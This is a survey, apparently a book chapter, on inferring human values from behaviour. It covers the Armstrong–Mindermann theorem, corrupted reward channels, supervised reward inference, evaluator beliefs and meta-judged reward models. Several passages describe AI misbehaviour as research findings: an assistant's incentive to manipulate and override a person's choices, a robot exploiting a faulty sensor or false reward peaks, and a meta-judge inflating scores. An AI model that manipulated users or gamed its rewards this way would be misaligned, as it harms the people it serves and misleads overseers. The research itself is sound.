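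These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but they don't quite show that it needs a longer program than the behaviour does. If behaviour comes from values and a biased planner, the shortest program that reproduces it might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The long failure to find a simple method is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out. Even if the conjecture is false, a learner still can't rule out the mirror image, so it is of little use because it can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

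The theorem therefore rules out only methods that reliably infer a person's values from behaviour, even all of it, with no added assumption except a general preference for simplicity. Machines can still predict or imitate people, since every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. Methods that assume something about the planner can also still work, and the theorem does not specify how much they must assume. Armstrong (2020) complains in *Learning human preferences* that readers tend to mistake the result for either an irrelevance or radical scepticism about knowing anything.

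The ambiguity also affects whether a machine can detect its own manipulation. Suppose an assistant shows a guest misleading advertisements for a casino hotel, and the guest starts booking it. The guest may be rational and like casinos after seeing the advertisements, or the advertisements may have overridden the guest's unchanged values. The booking fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant has an incentive to override a person even when it has the person's values right, because if the person is not fully rational, the assistant can score higher by those values by taking over the person's choices.

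### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a similar theorem about machines that receive rewards directly. They distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the machine observes, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reading for as long as the robot stays there.

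Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between the shower and baking cakes. The sensor reads 1 for each hour in the shower and 0 for each hour of baking. It may be right or may report the reverse of the truth in both places. The readings are the same either way, so the robot can't adapt its plan to the truth. If it spends k hours in the shower, it earns k if the sensor is right and 10 − k if the sensor is reversed. The best plan for each case earns 10, so whatever k is, the robot loses at least 5 in one of the cases, half of the most it could lose.

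The general theorem has the same proof. Every true reward function has a reversed counterpart that, with a matching corruption function, produces identical observations. Any policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best plan in hindsight) is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because this assumption removes any connection between what the robot observes and what is good.

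Their next result holds even when corruption is limited. Suppose there are ten risky states and at most two are corrupt. The robot can reach any state and stay there, and good states are common. A robot that treats its readings purely as evidence about the true reward can still lose 90% of the available reward in the long run. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it may settle in a bad one.

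The robot does much better if it can learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example through stories or a supervisor's careful evaluation. If at most q places distort what the robot observes, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q places gives the true reward, so three reports are enough when one place is corrupt. A report from a single place that the designers know to be safe would also be enough.

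This solution works better for faulty sensors than for faulty judgement. A sensor may fail only in the shower, but a guest who is wrong about what they enjoy may make the same mistake wherever the assistant asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

### Unlimited data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a machine that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

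The table is enough for imitation. A more accurate model of a chess player, for example, imitates the player better, but even a perfectly accurate model plays only as well as the player. To improve on the player, a machine needs information about which moves were mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't provide this, since a good model predicts the mistakes along with the other moves. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". Most such models treat people as noisily rational, whereas human decisions come from a messy mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. "Reproductive success" might be the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising, but nobody wants that answer.

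Chess is an easy case, because the rules define winning and a designer can assume that the player wants to win. Christiano accepts that value inference works in narrow areas like this, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that what a person really wants was never well defined. This worry goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the person has a reward function and concerns only whether a machine can find it.

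### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong proposes giving the learner "normative assumptions" about people's values, beliefs or biases, which it can't get from observation. One such assumption can break the tie between A and B. Suppose the user picks A three times and then says "I prefer A", and the designers assume that 80% of people who value A would say this, compared with 20% of people who value B. The probability that the user values A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.77, so the learner can also better interpret the user's later choices.

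This result depends entirely on the assumption about honesty. If the learner thinks the user is just as likely to say the opposite of what they mean as to tell the truth, both probabilities return to 0.5. Speech is also behaviour, and a machine can predict every word of a dishonest politician's speech without treating any of it as true. Armstrong argues that for this reason even all the world's psychology papers can't break the tie by themselves.

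Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples could help a machine interpret those papers. Designers would label some biases and preferences, and the machine would form the general categories. It could then read the papers as information about people instead of as more behaviour to predict. In a talk in July 2020, he guessed that the first 2% of this work might be the hardest and the rest easy. Researchers can also supply labelled data by pairing behaviour with known rewards, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does.

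In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise. Anchoring, the bias in the social security experiment, is formally very close to a taste, and may resemble one more than it resembles other biases, such as hindsight bias. The machine's category of "preferences" would then include some biases and beliefs, and the designers might not notice until the machine reached cases they hadn't labelled. Making the machine more intelligent wouldn't help if the categories were badly defined.

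Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated views, and such a gap may point to a bias. The comparison could reduce the number of labels designers need, but someone still has to decide which side of the gap is the mistake. A guest who tells the assistant they approve of early nights but keeps booking hotels with late bars may be weak-willed, or may just be saying what sounds respectable.

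A person's internal reasoning is another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and calls with a very strong hand after her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her desires are opposite in the two cases, but her action is the same. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell the cases apart, but only if they knew which part of it represented her estimate of her chance of winning.

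In his talk, Armstrong described an agent whose design is fully known, with boxes labelled as knowledge and preferences. If the labels were erased, an observer could put them back the other way round and still have a consistent account of the design. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that this treats anything in the head that affects decisions as a preference, when the ordinary idea of a preference is richer. Armstrong agreed, and said that each further assumption about what preferences are rules out many candidates, but that the assumptions in his example did not rule out nearly enough.

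Armstrong's research agenda on synthesising human preferences is meant to supply the missing assumptions. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, introduces it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inference and people build in the right assumptions and definitions. The main assumption is that a preference is a comparison a person makes in their mental model of the world, such as between being rich and being poor with everything else unchanged. Because these comparisons are inside the brain, the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. The machine would find them partly by asking short hypothetical questions, since long questioning might create new preferences.

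The agenda also uses meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Suppose a guest's liking for late bars has a weight of 5 and their liking for sleep has a weight of 4. The guest also wishes they cared less about bars, and this meta-preference lowers the weight on bars to 3. Sleep now has the greater weight, so the assistant can treat the guest's past bookings of noisy hotels as mistakes by the guest's own standards. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to be sensible might still leave bars with the greater weight. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and combines them into one utility function.

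Meta-preferences give people some say in how the machine interprets them, which makes this a more attractive assumption than a designer's private list of biases. But the designers still choose the rule for combining the weights, and the agenda does not settle how to handle meta-preferences that refer to themselves or to one another in a circle. The assistant also has to recognise meta-preferences, which can be difficult because a remark like the guest's "I really should stop going to bars" may be a considered wish or a joke.

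### How people read one another

People often distinguish each other's values from their mistakes, which the theorem seems to rule out. If someone books a noisy hotel and complains the next morning, a friend who sees this can easily conclude that the booking was a mistake. Schwarzer and colleagues cite research in which people had little trouble inferring and allowing for each other's errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong suggests that they rely on a built-in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, and partly project their own preferences onto other people. They do this so easily that they may not notice they are assuming anything. In his talk, he described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept.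 The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but the fix depends on the programmer's own view of what is worth reading. Such fixes work fairly well because people's values tend to be similar.

The objection is correct that workable assumptions exist, since every competent adult has a set. But they may be too long to write down, and a machine may not be able to extract them by watching people use them. It would first have to tell which parts of human behaviour were interpretation, which would require something like a theory of mind.

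People do not entirely share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. A hotel assistant that relied on one group's assumptions could misinterpret another group's bookings with complete confidence, and no one could detect the error from the bookings alone.

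## Learning the reading of the evidence from examples

The main practical way to learn how to read people's behaviour as evidence of their values is to start with cases where those values are known. Designers record what people do in these cases, fit a model of the link between values and behaviour, and use it to infer people's values when they are unknown. A chemist similarly checks a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known, before using it on a liquid whose temperature isn't.

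In the example with A and B, the learner couldn't distinguish a user who values A and chooses well from one who values B and chooses badly. Suppose the assistant first offers the user four choices between identical rooms at different prices. The designers assume that the user wants to pay less, and that the gap in value is again 1. A user with β = 1 picks the cheaper room all four times with probability 0.286, and a user with β = −1 does so with probability 0.005. If the user picks the cheaper room every time, the probability that β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and three picks of A then count as evidence that the user values A.

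| Known cases in which the user picked the better option | Probability that β = 1 | Probability that the user values A, after three picks of A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

In the bottom row, the learner concludes that the user wants B, which is correct if the user has mixed up the buttons. Further picks of A can't raise the 0.936 in the top row above 0.982, but more known cases can.

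Researchers have fitted parts of feedback models in this way for years. Schwarzer and colleagues cite studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's β or their false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Another study estimated people's driving skill using the safe assumption that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. One β per person may still be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as depending on the context and the answer a person is judging.

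### Learning a person's biases

No value of β can describe a systematic mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for random error can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for short-term pleasures, might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

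Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole planner. They represented it with a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network repeatedly calculates how good each square is from the squares around it, and training can adjust that calculation to match how a person plans. They first kept the maps, rewards and behaviour fixed and adjusted the network until its policies matched the behaviour. They then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until its policies matched new behaviour.

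They tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of person planned perfectly. Two discounted the future inconsistently. Of these, the naive one gave in to nearby temptations, and the sophisticated one took long detours to avoid them. The others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. The learner saw 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The table shows the reward an ideal planner would earn by following the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum.

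| Simulated person | Network trained to plan perfectly | Network trained to plan with random noise | Network trained on the person's known cases | Exact planning, assuming a rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Perfect planner with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
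| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning from known cases gave the best average. But Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about it, because replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score for the perfect planner from 86.9% to 98.1%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores far more than learning the biases raised them. In the full results, exact planning did better for all six people without noise, including the biased ones it described wrongly, but it failed badly for several of the noisy ones. Real people are noisy, so the learned planner looks safer.

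Shah and colleagues also tried a method that needs no known rewards. It starts with a network that plans perfectly, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. This method, which assumes that people are close to rational, averaged 86.4%. Without that starting point, the same joint training averaged only 2.6%. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, the network trained without that starting point predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62.0% for the network trained on known cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this pattern.

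### From behaviour straight to values

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to go directly from behaviour to rewards. Their method, supervised reward inference, needs a collection of tasks. Each task comes with some recorded behaviour, T₁ to T_N, and a set of states with their true rewards, R(s). One network, f, condenses the behaviour into a list of numbers. A second network, g, takes that list and a state, S, and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the average squared error:

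E[(g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)) − R(S))²]

Suppose the designers know the values of 100 people who picked A three times. If 94 of them value A at 1 and the other six value it at 0, the prediction with the lowest squared error for the next such person is 0.94. This is close to the answer from Bayes' rule in the first table, but the designers did not have to specify β or a model of how people choose.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards converge to the average true reward given the observed behaviour. A machine that plans with these predictions then does as well, on average, as anyone could with the same evidence. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that if every prediction is within δ of the right average, the machine loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the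 loss is at most 0.2.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, bounded and without gaps at the edges), total reward is bounded, and the reward function has no sudden jumps.
- The networks can represent the right answer, and there is a common limit on how sharply their predictions can change.
- Training finds the settings with the lowest possible error.
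- The training behaviour and rewards come from the same distribution as the cases in which the machine will use them, and the labelled states cover everywhere the machine could go.

Designers usually can't confirm that training has found the lowest possible error, and the last assumption is hard to meet outside a simulator. Even when all the assumptions hold, the method can learn only what the behaviour reveals. If people with opposite values behave identically, it will predict the average of those values.

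On the grid benchmark from Shah and colleagues, supervised reward inference came close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of people. It did at least as well as the learned planner for each, with 5,000 training examples and 2,000 more for validation. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it does better because it doesn't have to approximate a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, the inaccuracy that discouraged Shah and colleagues came from their method and isn't inherent in learning biases.

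The harder tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach a hidden goal, and in another it had to carry an object to one. A score of 1 meant reaching the goal, and 0 meant getting no closer to it. In some demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, so an imitator would go to the wrong place. Three standard imitation methods scored below zero on the reaching task, while supervised reward inference scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a robot trained on the true reward. These demonstrations resemble the user with β = −1, and the reversal did little harm because the method learned it from the training examples. The method also learned the carrying task from gestures in which the arm moved towards the goal without picking anything up, scoring 0.82, against 0.90 with the true reward.

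Random noise was a bigger problem than consistent mistakes, because a learner can undo a consistent mistake but can't recover information that noise has destroyed. The method also needed a lot of data. These are its scores with the mirror-image demonstrations:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
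| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The largest training set contains 12.8 million labelled states. A simulator can easily produce that many, but people couldn't label them all by hand. Where there were no labels, the learned reward function sometimes had false peaks, which the robot exploited, as Goodhart's law would predict. The carrying task was especially prone to this, partly because its reward jumps when the robot succeeds, which also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. When Schwarzer and colleagues had the network predict the goal's position instead of a reward, 80 tasks were enough for a score of 0.76 on carrying. But this works only if designers already know that the task consists of moving something to a position.

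### What evaluators believe

People who know exactly what they want may still misjudge what a machine has done when they rate it. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as evidence about what the evaluator believed they saw, so that the robot learns to value grasping rather than hovering.

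*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study of a related kind of belief. Changing what people believed about an agent's capabilities changed the preferences they gave. For example, someone might approve of a risky route because they wrongly expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as how scary a story is or whether a program contains a security flaw. Let λᵢ be the true strength of feature i, εᵢ the strength the evaluator believes it has, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator values it. Then

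true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and evaluator's score = Σ εᵢRᵢ

If designers know ε, each score gives them an equation for R. In one example, a child scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that the child values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Stories 1 and 3 then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four scores are enough to predict what the child will think of any story, if no other features matter.

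The scores leave an ambiguity if some change to R would alter the value of a possible behaviour without altering any score. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples. They illustrate this with a reviewer who scores four programs, one of which has a security flaw that the reviewer misses. The scores then give no information about how the reviewer values such flaws, and a learner could even conclude that flaws are good. If the reviewer also scores a fifth program and notices its flaw, the learner can use that program to work out how bad such flaws are, then apply the result to the program the reviewer misread. So evaluators don't have to catch every problem, but they must notice each kind at least sometimes.

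This calculation requires designers to know what evaluators believe, which they rarely do. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows, and if it has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, and using its internal activations as the features. Designers would give the model what the evaluator saw and fit a linear function from its activations to the evaluator's scores. They would then give it the full record of what happened and apply the same function to the new activations.

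Matching a model's beliefs to an evaluator's is most plausible when the evaluator lacks information, for example because the camera had a bad angle. Designers can then withhold the same information from the model. If the evaluator had all the information but misunderstood it, the model must reproduce the same misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model's activations can sometimes indicate that a statement is false even when the model asserts it, so a model imitating a careless reviewer may still represent the flaw internally. The fitted function could then attribute some of the reviewer's approval to the flaw. Lang and Forré report no experiments, so their work doesn't establish how serious this problem would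 be.

### People who are still learning what they want

The methods above assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people often have to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer experiences how good each film is, but the recommendation system receives only the viewer's choices. It has to estimate the viewer's values while the viewer is still discovering them.

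What the system can learn depends on how the viewer learns. The viewer may be a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then simply guess that the viewer's last choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the system's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T).

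But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no system can reliably learn the rest of such a viewer's values. One viewer who watches only thrillers may value nothing else, while another may like every genre equally. Both have no regrets and behave identically. The system can keep recommending thrillers, but it has no basis for choosing another genre when they run out.

The system can learn more if the viewer sometimes chooses less preferred options, as the Boltzmann model assumes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that the viewer follows this model using their current estimates of what they like, and that these estimates approach the truth. The system can then infer values from how often the viewer has chosen each option:

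estimated value of a = (1/β) × log(share of choices that went to a) + a constant

Suppose β = 1 and the viewer first watches ten thrillers, ten comedies and ten documentaries, then settles into watching 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. The true gap in value between comedies and documentaries is log 3, or 1.10. After 100 films in total, the first 30 still distort the counts, and the estimated gap is about 0.60. After 1,000 films it is 1.03. In general, if the viewer's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the system's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error shrinks. The guarantee is weaker when the viewer rarely chooses some of the options.

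These results avoid the need for known cases by assuming that people eventually learn to get what they want, so a viewer who settles permanently into a habit they would be better off without will look like someone who enjoys it. The frequency method also requires the designers to supply β, which they may have to estimate from known cases. The system in this analysis only watches, whereas a real recommendation system also influences which genres a viewer tries. It remains open whether a system can match a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities as quickly as Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture.

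### When the known cases mislead

Someone has to know the values in the known cases. Experimenters can assign preferences to participants, as Lin and colleagues did in their flight-booking games, but people may choose less carefully when the preferences aren't their own. Designers can also pick cases where the answer seems obvious, but they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the user in the hotel example wants the more expensive room because an employer is paying and the user collects loyalty points. The user picks it four times, and the learner becomes 98.2% sure that β = −1. After three picks of A, it gives only a 6.4% chance that the user values A, although the user has chosen well every time. Unlike an ordinary mistake about values, which affects one inference, a mistake about the known cases affects how the learner reads all later evidence.

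People may also behave differently outside the known cases. Shah and colleagues think it reasonable that people plan in the same way across variations of one task, but expect their biases to differ between tasks. Suppose there is an 80% chance that skill at comparing prices carries over to choosing between A and B, and that otherwise β is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Four perfect known choices then give β = 1 a probability of 0.886 instead of 0.982, and even unlimited known choices can't raise it above 0.9. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses different rationality settings for a person's first demonstrations and for later ones that target particular features, even though both share the same underlying values, because people pay attention to different things in each.

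Supervised reward inference is also sensitive to changes in what people want, because it learns one map that combines how people express their values with how common those values are. A network trained on business travellers might therefore misjudge honeymooners because more of them like lighthouses, even if both groups use the word "weird" in the same way. A learned planner keeps the two separate, so designers can correct the prior without retraining the planner.

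The rule for learning the reading is fixed, and so is the range of readings it can learn. Suppose a user always clicks the option on the left, and the cheaper room happened to be on the left in all four known cases. A learner limited to β = 1 and β = −1 will assign a 98.2% probability to the user choosing well. Shuffling the positions would expose the problem, but the learner still couldn't identify the habit, because neither reading describes it. A neural network can represent many more readings, but its designers still choose how to score them, and the network will keep the reading it learned until they retrain it.

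The choice of score can change a booking. Suppose 100 guests called a lighthouse "weird", and ten of them value lighthouses at 1 and the rest at 0. For the next guest who says this, a network that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 0.1, while one that minimises absolute error will predict the median, 0. If a plain inn is worth 0.05 to everyone, the first network will book the lighthouse and the second will book the inn.

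## Learning the loss by which values are scored

A designer who can't decide between two losses, such as squared error and absolute error, can have a machine choose. Each loss picks a value function, and the machine checks which of the picked value functions works out better. Learning then becomes a nested problem with two lines:

V\*(λ) = the V that minimises L(V; D, λ)

λ\* = the λ that minimises M(V\*(λ); D′)

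The inner learner solves the first line by finding the value function V that minimizes a given loss L on the evidence D. The outer learner solves the second line by adjusting λ, the settings of L, such as the weight on each kind of evidence. It scores each value function the inner learner finds, using an outer loss M and separate evidence D′. The machine learns V and λ, but M and the range of losses that λ can describe stay fixed.

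Suppose a hotel guest has given high ratings to several hotels beside motorways but has also written down the rule "never anything near a motorway". One candidate value function ignores motorways. It has an error of 0.1 on the ratings and 0.6 on the rule. The other candidate penalises motorways and has an error of 0.4 on the ratings and 0.1 on the rule. If w is the weight on ratings, the loss is

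L = w × (error on ratings) + (1 − w) × (error on the rule)

| Weight on ratings, w | Loss for "ignores motorways" | Loss for "penalises motorways" | Value function picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Ignores motorways |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | Penalises motorways |

The candidates tie at w = 0.625. Suppose M counts complaints over the next ten stays, and the guest complains four times under the first value function and once under the second. The outer learner will then choose a weight below 0.625. If M is instead based on star ratings at checkout, and the guest rates the motorway hotels highly because of their breakfast, it may choose a weight above 0.625. The outer learner can't distinguish w = 0.1 from w = 0.6, because both pick the same value function for this guest, although they might pick different ones for another guest.

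*Meta-Aligner* (2026) describes a similar method for language models with several objectives. A separate network sets the weights on the objectives, and training alternates between it and the language model. The network learns to propose weights that bring high reward and that the current language model can readily follow. The second requirement might favour objectives the model already meets well. For example, an assistant that is good at pleasing raters might end up with more weight on ratings.

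### Learned objectives in reinforcement learning

Most of the clearest results on nested learning come from reinforcement learning. The inner learner there usually picks a policy instead of a value function, so the learning happens one level lower, but the structure is the same. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) presented a system that learns its own update rule, the procedure by which an agent changes in response to experience. The system learned the rule only from toy environments, yet agents that used it achieved reasonable scores on Atari games.

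Oh et al. (2025) developed this approach on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. In their system, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network defines the agent's loss. Many agents train with this loss, each in its own environment, and the outer learner adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. A meta-network trained on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. Its agents also make predictions whose meaning the designers left to the outer learner, and some of these came to anticipate large rewards.

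Unlike people, these environments don't adapt to the agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of how a discovered rule will perform when an agent works with a teammate who is also learning. A guest who starts giving harsher ratings because the assistant ignores mild ones would be such a teammate.

Other researchers search for losses written as programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models propose whole training procedures, each built around a loss, while the agent's network design stays fixed. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites earlier work closer to value learning, which used evolutionary search to find better objectives for training language models on people's preferences.

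Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, learned a reward function in the form of a short formula. A small language model, the proposer, combines four scores. The first, g₁, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The others, g₂, g₃ and g₄, rate the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

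reward = g₁ + g₂ × (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

An agent that succeeds with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 receives a reward of 1.25. Each formula is used to train a separate agent, whose success rate on validation tasks becomes the proposer's reward. This takes a lot of compute, since eight formulas at each of eight steps would require 64 training runs.

Cheng and colleagues tested the formulas in two text-based simulations, one of household tasks and one of school science. The table gives success rates on kinds of tasks the agents had not seen in training.

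| Reward used in training | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Equal average of the four scores | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| Best earlier method, with a hand-designed reward | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| One learned formula | 65.0% | 30.1% |
| A new learned formula for each stage of training | 76.4% | 31.3% |

The gains were smaller in mathematics, where a correct answer is already a good signal. On a set of school problems, an agent trained with the learned formula scored 79.2%, compared with 75.8% for one rewarded only for correct answers. With the same number of trials, agents scored 77.2% using formulas from GPT-4o, a much larger model that did not learn from the trials, and 76.5% using random formulas. So the improvement came mainly from learning which formulas worked rather than from trying many of them.

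In another test, Cheng and colleagues reversed one of the scores so that it penalised correct formatting, and the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. It could do this because the success check provided separate information about what the user valued. The learner in the example with A and B had only the user's picks, so it could never discover a reversed sign.

These results measure how much it helps to learn one more level on tasks where success is easy to check. The outer target is still a task score, based on whether the simulator registers the task as finished or whether the agent's answer matches the correct one. No similar check can determine whether an assistant has understood what a guest values.

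### Judges that are themselves judged

For open-ended requests, developers often have a language model score the answers. This judge then serves as the loss for the model that writes them, and a second judge can train the first. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model does all three jobs:

- As the actor, it writes seven answers to each request.
- As the judge, it scores each answer eleven times on a five-point rubric. The actor then trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
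- As the meta-judge, it takes the answer whose scores varied most, compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, and picks the more accurate judgment in each pair. The judge trains on the results.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to everyday requests and the scores are corrected for answer length. The original model won 22.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. After four rounds of training it won 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same method without a meta-judge. Training the judge therefore seems to have helped, though the ratings came from another language model.

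The meta-judge soon became biased towards higher scores, though. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which made good answers harder to distinguish from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

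The rubric never changed. One of its five points depends partly on whether the answer is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. The meta-judge could penalise a judgment for misapplying this criterion, but the procedure had no way to remove it, even if it had little to do with how good an answer was.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used human experts to supervise both kinds of judge. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its errors and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a step. A verifier that gave it 0.5 but listed a different, sound step as the error would still receive the full reward.

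Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier could lose its whole reward for inventing an error. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, so the verifier may partly have learned what earns a high grade from the meta-verifier.

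The finished system, which uses the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs, provides better evidence. Human experts gave that model's best proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier also replaced human annotators entirely, and in spot checks their labels agreed well with expert opinion. Shao and colleagues say this is partly because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. If the same is true of values, people could give useful feedback on a judge even where they would struggle to judge the answers themselves. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an error in a proof, whereas people agree much less about errors in judgments about abortion or bringing up children.

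### Principles and rubrics written by models

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write its own principles for each request before scoring the answers. For a question about motorway hotels, it might write that quiet matters more than price. When the model is trained on several answers to the same request, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the top score to the answer that a preference dataset marks as best, and −1 otherwise.

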